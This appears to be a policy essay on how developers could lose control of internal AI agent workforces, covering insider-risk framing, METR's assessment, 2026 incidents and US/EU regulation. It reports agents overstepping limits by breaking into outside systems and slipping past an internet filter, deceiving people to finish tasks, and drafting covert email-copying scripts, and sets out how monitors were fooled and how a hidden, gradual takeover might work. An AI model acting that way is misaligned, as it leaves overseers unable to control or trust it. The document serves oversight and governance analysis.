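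A developer could lose control of its internal AI workforce gradually, through steps that could each be sensible. In a similar way, a family might give a helpful neighbour a spare key, then the alarm code, then access to a bank account so that he can pay the plumber, although they would never have agreed to all three on the first day. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and a generic company, so they show how control could erode, not that it has eroded at any particular developer.

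A plot is harder to keep secret when more agents are involved. Suppose each of 30,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance per month of writing something that exposes the plan. If those chances are independent, the probability that all the agents keep the secret for a month is about 5%. With only 300 agents, the probability is about 97%, but 300 agents can do far less.

The chances that individual copies reveal a plan may not be independent, because copies that think alike may also stay silent in the same situations. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) reports that most leading AI systems readily recognise when someone is monitoring them, but only some interfere with the monitor. Recognising a monitor would help an agent hide a plan, but hiding it every time across thousands of different tasks is much harder.

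### The AI model as an insider

Companies and governments have long employed people who could do them great damage. Terry Childs, San Francisco's principal network engineer, didn't have to break into the city's fibre-optic network to deny other people control over parts of it, because he already had legitimate control of the network.

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that AI models can now pose the same danger as human insiders. An insider, in their account, has authorised access and does harm, intentionally or not, so a careless employee counts as well as a spy. AI models increasingly have such access. They run on classified American military networks, and the military's platform GenAI.mil has more than 1.3 million users. Pistillo and colleagues also cite tests in which models sabotaged work, blackmailed people or tried to copy their own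 weights elsewhere, though they acknowledge that models may not behave this way in ordinary use.

Results from simulations of model behaviour can quickly go out of date. In one set, most models had some tendency to blackmail people, but an article in Lawfare notes that Anthropic later reported a rate "near zero" for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The article still treats the problem as serious, because a model under pressure, with access, a goal and a way to act, may do other things that its employer never authorised.

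Pistillo and colleagues also object that most American rules on insider risk apply to "a person", so the programmes that vet and monitor staff may not cover AI. They want the government to test models in the settings where the models will work, monitor them continuously and block harmful actions. According to RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, people who protect organisations from insiders mostly aren't thinking about AI, and AI experts mostly aren't thinking about insiders.

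Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, made the comparison between AI models and human insiders prominent in October 2026 with a post called "Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era". Financial Express' *'Insider risks'* quotes him as saying that models are insider risks "not because they are necessarily malicious", but because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. According to *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026), he pointed out that companies already know how to manage powerful insiders by establishing who they are, limiting what they can do and logging what they do. He wants the controls on an AI model to sit outside the model and to include an emergency brake that lets an authorised person stop it mid-task.

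Nadella's advice is mostly sensible, and it doesn't depend on settling whether models have hidden aims. Microsoft has a commercial interest in it, though. Nine days after the post, Riley (2026) reported in *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* that the company was introducing products for this purpose.

The comparison with human employees fails in one important respect. A bank that requires two people to open its vault relies on the fact that dishonest employees are usually few and differ from their colleagues. Two copies of one model would give the bank much less protection, because a disloyalty in their shared weights would probably affect both.

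One of the seven Nadella principles listed in NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* (2026) is that no model should verify its own work, so a different model or an independent mechanism should help check any high-impact action. A bank that can buy from several developers can do this easily. But a developer that wants its most capable model checked by an equally capable one may have to rely on a rival's product, or settle for an older model of its own with much the same training.

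Other differences favour the employer. A company can copy a model it suspects, put the copies through ten thousand fake audits and read roughly what each one was thinking, which it couldn't do with a human accountant.

It also isn't clear that a model has a motive in the way an embezzler does. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares a safety exercise about a company called RobotCorp with British guidance on human insiders. The exercise assumes that the AI is misaligned and tests whether monitoring would catch it. According to the paper, however, an agent without motivation might never scheme. The paper also notes that people and AI could do harm together, with or without realising it. One example would be an executive plotting with copies of a model that are loyal to him.

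### METR's test of means, motive and opportunity

METR has tried to find out how close real agents are to starting a takeover of this kind. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and described how they used and monitored AI internally. METR sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards).

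METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent, the skills they would most need to carry out a hidden plan.

The evidence on motive was mixed. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions in order to finish the work, or to look as if they had. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

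As for opportunity, the companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But nobody was monitoring the researcher's notes, an advantage the models lacked. METR thought that monitors with access to those notes would have exposed the plan almost immediately. The best models of the time had to write out long chains of reasoning, so their plans would have been on record. *AI 2027* expected its own story to turn out much better under this condition.

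METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. These conclusions don't mean that agents actually started a rogue deployment.

The companies had a good deal of influence over the report. Any of them could leave the project without the public finding out, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. They could also remove non-public information, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the material was highly relevant to its conclusions. They could not veto the public report, but METR admits that its need for good relations with them affected its decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible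 nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

The findings also date from the spring of 2026. METR expected agents to be able to sustain more robust rogue deployments within months. In July, OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until six days after its agents' attack on Hugging Face had ended, so by then agents could run a sizeable unauthorised operation before the company realised. The agents never had to survive a determined effort to shut them down, a harder test that METR thought they would fail.

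### When agents reached outside systems

In 2026, AI agents reached the systems of several organisations, including Hugging Face, without permission. *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* (CBS News, 2026) covers three occasions on which Claude got into outside organisations' systems. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth in September. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five disclosed cases at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in which agents left a test environment and reached a real organisation. It also describes a study by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%.

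In September, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had interacted with several American government websites in unexpected ways (Global News, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, 2026).

The case involving Google's models took place outside the company. A research firm, Trajectory Labs, gave about 40 agents the impossible task of finding the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian-language account, says the agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, the institute that runs the mathematics test. Epoch set up a channel for them to message its staff, and 487 messages arrived in three hours. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some agents noticed the switch and found their way back to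 the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

The public list of cases is certainly incomplete. *AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes. In November, California sued OpenAI. According to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* (2026), a Czech news report, the suit alleges that the company's own investigation found at least 80 cases of agents acting outside their limits. OpenAI disputes the state's account and says the whole industry faces these risks.

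### What the incidents suggest about motive

Most of the detailed cases began with a test or a task that the agent was trying to complete. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes OpenAI describing its agents' actions in July as "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". Russell, speaking at a conference in November, described the same events as a significant loss of control, because the agents had taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. Both descriptions may be right, because a developer can lose control of its infrastructure even if the agents took it over only to complete a test.

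*The Missing Boundary* (2026) helps explain how agents with ordinary tasks come to overstep their authority. Its experiment varied the pressure on an agent to reach its goal, whether the constraints on it had weakened, and whether an unsafe action was available. Weakened constraints and an available unsafe action together raised the rate of lost control from 0% to 55%, while pressure made matters only somewhat worse. In a further 250 runs across ten ordinary kinds of work, with all three conditions present, agents overstepped their authority in 62% of runs. They could have done each task properly, and nobody had told them to misbehave.

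These cases show that agents can find and use ways out of environments their developers thought were closed. But the agents didn't need a lasting aim to overstep, so an agent getting into a company's systems during a test isn't good evidence that it has a hidden plan.

The absence of power-seeking in these records is only mildly reassuring, however, because a patient agent seeking power would behave well in the situations where a careless agent chasing a high score reveals itself. Agent-4, for example, never attacks an outside website, because it expects its developer to give it everything it needs. Developers also mostly learn about agents that cause visible problems, so their records would contain many careless agents even if patient ones existed.

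One case is harder to explain as an attempt to complete a task. Hindustan Times reports that in the autumn an OpenAI agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions, but isn't sure. If so, a safety measure led to scripts that look very much like espionage, and people who read only the scripts could easily have inferred a motive the agent didn't have.

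Stix and colleagues classify loss of control by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, with human extinction as the main example. The known cases of 2026 look like deviations, although Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks dealing with the one that affected the company.

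### From a research lead to control of the world

A misaligned workforce, or an executive with loyal copies, that took control of a leading AI company would have excellent software and a great many chips, but no territory, army or power to tax. Carlucci and colleagues treat losses to the developer separately from losses to society to keep their analysis manageable, but they note that one can lead to the other, as when stolen technology spreads out of control.

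In September, Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm like the one in July might take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of computers that obey an intruder instead of their owners. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports his estimate that this could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Such an attack would be a disaster, and the attacker could make demands. But it wouldn't enable the attacker to govern, just as a gang can't govern a city merely by cutting off its water, and the demands would give everyone a reason to unite against the attacker.

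The strongest argument that a workforce could go further is that no AI would have to take anything by force. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to bring society to a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough resources and permissions that a trigger such as misalignment or a malfunction would cause a loss of control. Armies, banks and electricity companies would have given AI this access themselves, because it was useful and their competitors were doing the same.

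A research lead matters a great deal in this argument because the developer with the best model is likely to sell it to the most institutions. Any fault or loyalty in the model's weights could then spread to all of them. This process has begun in a small way. Pistillo and colleagues cite reports that the American military uses systems containing AI to identify and prioritise targets in live operations. If the military used the developer's next model, the AI workforce that designed it would have designed part of the military's equipment from inside the laboratory.

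The strongest counterargument is that AI depends on people to keep running. Chips need electricity, cooling, repairs and eventually replacement, and people do nearly all of that work. An AI that attacked humanity before robots could replace those people would soon stop running. Building enough robots requires mines, factories and years of construction, all of which governments can see. A six-month research lead, even if it equals several years of normal progress, is short compared with the time it takes to build an industry. Meanwhile, the state could send soldiers to the datacentre, and rival developers would be catching up.

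A defender of the takeover argument can reply that the AI doesn't need to attack the people it depends on. It could pay them to keep the power stations running, and they would do so without knowing or caring who gave the orders. This is a good reply, but the takeover it describes lacks the speed that made the classic argument so alarming. A slow takeover would have to stay hidden through many generations of models, and people would have a new chance to find the fault in each one. If each generation brought a 20% chance of discovery, the plan would have only about an 11% chance of surviving ten of them. That chance would be higher if the workforce had learned to tamper with the tests. If research moved fast enough, the ten generations might also take only a few years.

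Dependence on people is therefore a much stronger argument against a sudden takeover by an AI workforce without robots than against a gradual one. A gradual takeover is harder if institutions don't all rely on the same model. If a government bought AI for its army, electricity grid and police from three different developers, a plotter would have to corrupt all three, unless the developers' models already had the same fault.

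## Who can see and stop an internal workforce

Rival developers and governments can resist a dangerous AI workforce only if they know about it. If the most dangerous of five developers hid its best model and its failures, having five developers could be almost as dangerous as having one, because nobody would oppose its AI workforce in time.

When a company sells a model, customers complain about it, researchers test it and competitors study it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a model used only inside the company gets none of this scrutiny, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them. Regulators can see more of what happens inside other dangerous industries. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must show regulators their plans for a trial before it starts.

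AI rules mostly follow product law, in which a company's main duties begin when it sells the product. An internal model may never reach a comparable point. A team might try a new model on Monday, let it edit some code on Thursday and depend on it by spring, without anyone deciding to "deploy" it.

### What the rules require

Kwon and Casper compared the main American and European rules as of January 2026. The table shows what the three sets of rules passed or approved by then require for models that a company uses only internally.

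| Rules | What the developer reports | Who receives it | What the rules omit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use; critical safety incidents within 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The test results behind the summaries, and any independent check on them |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar summaries; incidents within 72 hours; a registration every two years | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The same, plus protection for whistleblowers |
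| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice | A general description of the company's safety processes; serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | Detailed reports on models that the company never puts on the market |

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. They must review their assessments when they decide to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The law doesn't define "extensively", so a company could dispute whether three hundred agents count, though thirty thousand surely would.

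The company also decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February. By March its abilities may be very different, although the company considered each change too small to mention. The next quarterly summary might reveal the difference, but the state would have to trust the company that the summary was accurate.

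California also limits the incidents that companies must report to those involving deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe, such as 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did not physically hurt anyone, so companies might not have to report a similar attack.

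Employees can fill some of these gaps. SB 53 protects employees who report a concern if their work involves critical safety risks, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report. But an employee has to notice the problem first, and a company that replaces its researchers with copies of an AI model will have fewer employees to do so.

New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, is nearly identical to California's on internal use. Unlike California's, it requires developers to register, so the state will know whom to question. But the state will learn from registration only that a developer exists, not which models it runs internally or how capable they are. The law also covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

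People can reasonably disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use. The Act applies to general-purpose models that a company places on the market, and a purely internal model is never placed on the market. Kwon and Casper nonetheless think the Act reaches most internal models. It also applies to AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", and a recital (an explanatory passage in the law) treats a model as being on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. Developers have to connect a model to tools and company computers before it can work as an agent, which looks a lot like building a system.

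The same recital excludes models used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers its research agents, but a regulator could reply that the agents' work is essential because it builds the product the developer will sell next year.

The Act also exempts systems made solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this exemption covers, for example, a model that safety researchers train for an experiment, but not agents that speed up the development of a commercial product. These boundaries were legally untested when they wrote. Their argument concerns systems that a company uses within the EU, so an American developer might try to avoid the rules by keeping its agents in the US.

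Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to assess severe risks throughout a model's life, and to reassess them after changes such as giving the model new tools. This suits internal models better than a single check before release. But each company judges for itself whether a change has seriously weakened its case that the model is safe.

President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it gives regulators no right to demand reports. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These could help a company catch misaligned agents, but they would be a weaker defence against a chief executive who had influence over both the board and the choice of auditor.

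### What California and Congress may add

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required the largest developers to have outside safety audits and a "kill switch". He returned to both ideas after the summer's incidents. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that his 18 September order asked for proposals to place independent verifiers inside AI companies and to make loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face attack reportable.

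The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. The state would set minimum standards itself, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours, prove that they can shut their models down, and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

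These measures would apply to internal AI workforces much more directly than SB 53 does. Testing during development would cover models that never become products, and the state would get some warning from the figures on computing power if a company was handing its research over to AI. For now, the measures are only recommendations. California's legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

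The most ambitious proposal is a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office describes as a model designing its own successor without human input. A legislature would need a tighter definition, because a company could have one employee glance at and approve each of its agents' designs, then truthfully say that a human had taken part.

Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by early December. The main candidate is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, which would require independent audits and incident reports. The bill would cover only developers whose models take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original version would also have stopped states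 from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting.

Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. The new version would also require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, and by the end of November Trahan had published only an outline. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which may improve the bill's chances in the new year.

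Another pending bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights, but the department could still miss an internal model. It would have to know which developer to ask, and the bill's ban on deploying a model without complying applies only when the model is made available outside the company. Kwon and Casper note that a company could break the law for years without the government finding out.

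Two bills would give the federal government emergency powers as well. The FRONTIER Act would give them to the Secretary of Commerce, and the AI Kill Switch Act to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Officials would still need a way to learn of an emergency.

### How much people inside the companies see

Governments depend on developers' reports, which are limited by what the developers themselves know. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that less than 0.01% of agents' activity reaches a person whose job is to review it for safety. The figure combines separate evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI.

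Automatic monitors at Anthropic flag one or two of every thousand transcripts, which are records of an agent's work. They raise roughly 100,000 flags a week, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million transcripts. People read about 50 of these transcripts, or 0.00005% to 0.0001% of the total. For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues infer from the company's figures that 0.001% to 0.01% of the records from internal coding agents went to people for review. They chose 0.01% as a cautious upper limit for both companies.

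Anthropic's calculation covers only the company's most-used internal platform and leaves out ordinary supervision, such as an engineer reading code her agent has just written. People therefore look at more than 0.01% of agents' work, though an engineer who wants working code may not be looking for sabotage.

A company could object that the percentage makes its oversight sound much worse than it is. AI monitors check nearly all of the activity on the platforms they cover, and people read the cases that look most worrying after several rounds of filtering. Similarly, a bank uses software to pick out suspicious card payments rather than asking its staff to read every one, and nobody concludes that the bank ignores fraud.

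That is a good objection to judging oversight by the percentage alone, but it means safety depends heavily on the filters. Suppose 20 of a week's 100,000 flags show real sabotage. People who read 50 flags at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 20. Nearly all the protection comes from AI that ranks the right cases first, and Anthropic says it has not extensively tested its summarising and human review steps.

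Monitoring also has gaps. OpenAI says it monitors its leading models in "most" settings, and its agents have sometimes launched other agents with monitoring switched off. Even where monitors are running, they may share the agents' blind spots, because both can come from the same training run.

Human reviewers can also fall behind. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company where people review 50 a week. At that rate, the backlog would take almost two years to clear. The company would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency, but thousands of agents could do a great deal while the new reviewers learned what to look for.

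### What companies could disclose

Pistillo and colleagues want a federal standards body to decide what every leading developer must disclose about its use of agents. Companies could publish this information or give it to the government in confidence, and independent assessors would check it.

Their main suggestion is to measure how well review works instead of how much is done. A company would plant known faults in its agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and count how many got past both the monitors and the human reviewers. American airports test security staff in a similar way, by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images. Companies would also report how long they took to notice, review and fix problems.

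A company would also disclose how independently its agents carry out each kind of research, how much computing power they can use without asking, and which decisions it reserves for people. To check whether people are really making those decisions, it could mix bad proposals in with good ones and count how many of the bad ones people reject.

Such tests could produce flattering results, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. A company that plants its own faults may also choose ones that are easy to find. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, already runs such tests on Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors. It could therefore benefit if governments required them, though it also knows better than most how the monitors fail.

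The proposals are more useful against misaligned copies than against an executive who commands obedient ones. If a chief executive is planning to seize power, a rule that reserves important decisions for humans may just leave them to him. Outsiders would learn more from knowing how much computing power he controls and who else can see how he uses it. If companies report only in confidence, rival developers still won't know what threat they face, so the government will have to do most of the resisting.

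### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic showed in 2026 that a developer can still stop some of its most valuable work. OpenAI announced in August that, after the Hugging Face attack, it had paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic, which had disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

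OpenAI went further in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run had got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would also pause all other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models. Since agents do nearly all their work with tools, this came close to halting the work of its most capable agents. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites, so more than one event may have prompted it.

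The company said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. It gave no date, but it had evidently resumed much of this work by November, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra and reported that its researchers were using more agent labour than in August.

These pauses are evidence that companies can stop despite competition. Managers at two leading companies gave up weeks of work in a close race, and there is no sign that their agents prevented them. This also fits METR's judgment in the spring that a developer could shut down a rogue deployment if it made this a high priority.

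But in each case the company had already seen something go wrong. A workforce that behaved well while it waited for more power would give managers no such reason to stop. Even when misbehaviour is visible, managers can be too slow to stop it. Pistillo and colleagues quote OpenAI's timeline for the agent that contacted the chatbot: a monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and the company ended the run two and a half hours after that. This is quick for a human organisation, but an agent working at machine speed can do a lot in two and a half hours.

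Switching off agents will also set a company back further as they do more of its research. Suppose research goes twice as fast with agents as without them. If the company switches them off for two weeks and its people carry on alone, it loses as much progress as those people would make in two weeks. If agents make research ten times as fast, it loses as much as they would make in eighteen weeks. The company may also have fewer people who remember how to do the work, and its competitors may keep going.

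If managers decide whether to pause their company's AI agents, they can choose to keep them running. To protect against that, someone outside the company needs the power to stop the agents, as California's panel has proposed, and has to learn about the problem early enough to use it. A shorter reporting deadline helps only once the company knows about an incident, and OpenAI didn't notice July's attack until it was over.

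### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator working inside an AI company could learn about an internal model long before it appeared in a product or an incident report. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to have such evaluators and committed Anthropic to having them without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

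The promises have not yet become a firm system. In late November, Pistillo and colleagues still wrote that companies and governments had "expressed interest" in embedded evaluations, and that existing and proposed rules mostly do not require evaluators to examine how companies hand research over to agents. California passed a law in September that sets up independent verification organisations, but the proposal to put them inside the companies still needs legislation.

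METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic give some idea of what embedded evaluators could do, though METR could not publish most of its decisive evidence. According to Pistillo and colleagues, METR had also planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but this check was dropped partway through the project.

Evaluators also need the companies to keep giving them access. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. California's panel suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. It also suggested that the state license auditors and revoke the licences of those who lose their independence or expertise. These measures would reduce the pressure to please a client, but an assigned auditor would still rely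 on the company's staff to explain what the auditor was examining.

An evaluator must also be free to report its findings to someone outside the company. If it can report only to managers, it might help them discover a misaligned workforce. But if the managers ignored the warning or were themselves the danger, rival developers and governments would have no information from the evaluator to act on.
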